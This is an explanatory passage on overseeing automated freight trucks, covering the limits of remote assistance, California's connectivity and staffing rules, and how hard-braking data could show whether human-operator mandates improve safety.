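Remote assistance avoids that problem and costs less than a driver in each cab, since one person can serve several trucks. However, many trucks may need help at once. If a crash closed a freeway and ten trucks stopped behind it, one assistant who spent three minutes on each would reach the last truck after 27 minutes. SB 1246 requires at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, but only for passenger services. The data link can also fail over a whole area, which is why California requires a redundant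 network and a plan for losing the connection. An assistant can also approve the wrong manoeuvre even when the link works.

These measures work best together. Remote assistants can handle a confusing road closure, local technicians can move a truck that has broken down, and neither has to react within a second. The truck still needs a system that can detect a hazard and brake by itself at freeway speed.

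### Measuring the effect of a mandate

A before-and-after study would be the most direct way to find out whether requiring a human makes trucks safer. No such study is possible in California yet, because heavy automated trucks could not be legally tested there until August 2026. Kentucky's temporary requirement would provide useful evidence only if companies ran enough automated trucks there both before and after it expired.

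California's staged permits will allow a rough comparison, since each company has to report on a supervised stage and then on a driverless one. Crash counts will provide little evidence, because a company whose trucks crashed as often as human-driven ones would expect fewer than one police-reported crash in each stage.

Hard braking is a more promising measure. Suppose a company's trucks braked hard 50 times in 500,000 miles with an operator aboard, then 80 times over the same distance in the driverless stage. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of a gap that large. The DMV would still need to know whether the software, routes and weather had stayed the same, and whether the extra braking was dangerous or a response to hazards that an operator would have handled earlier.
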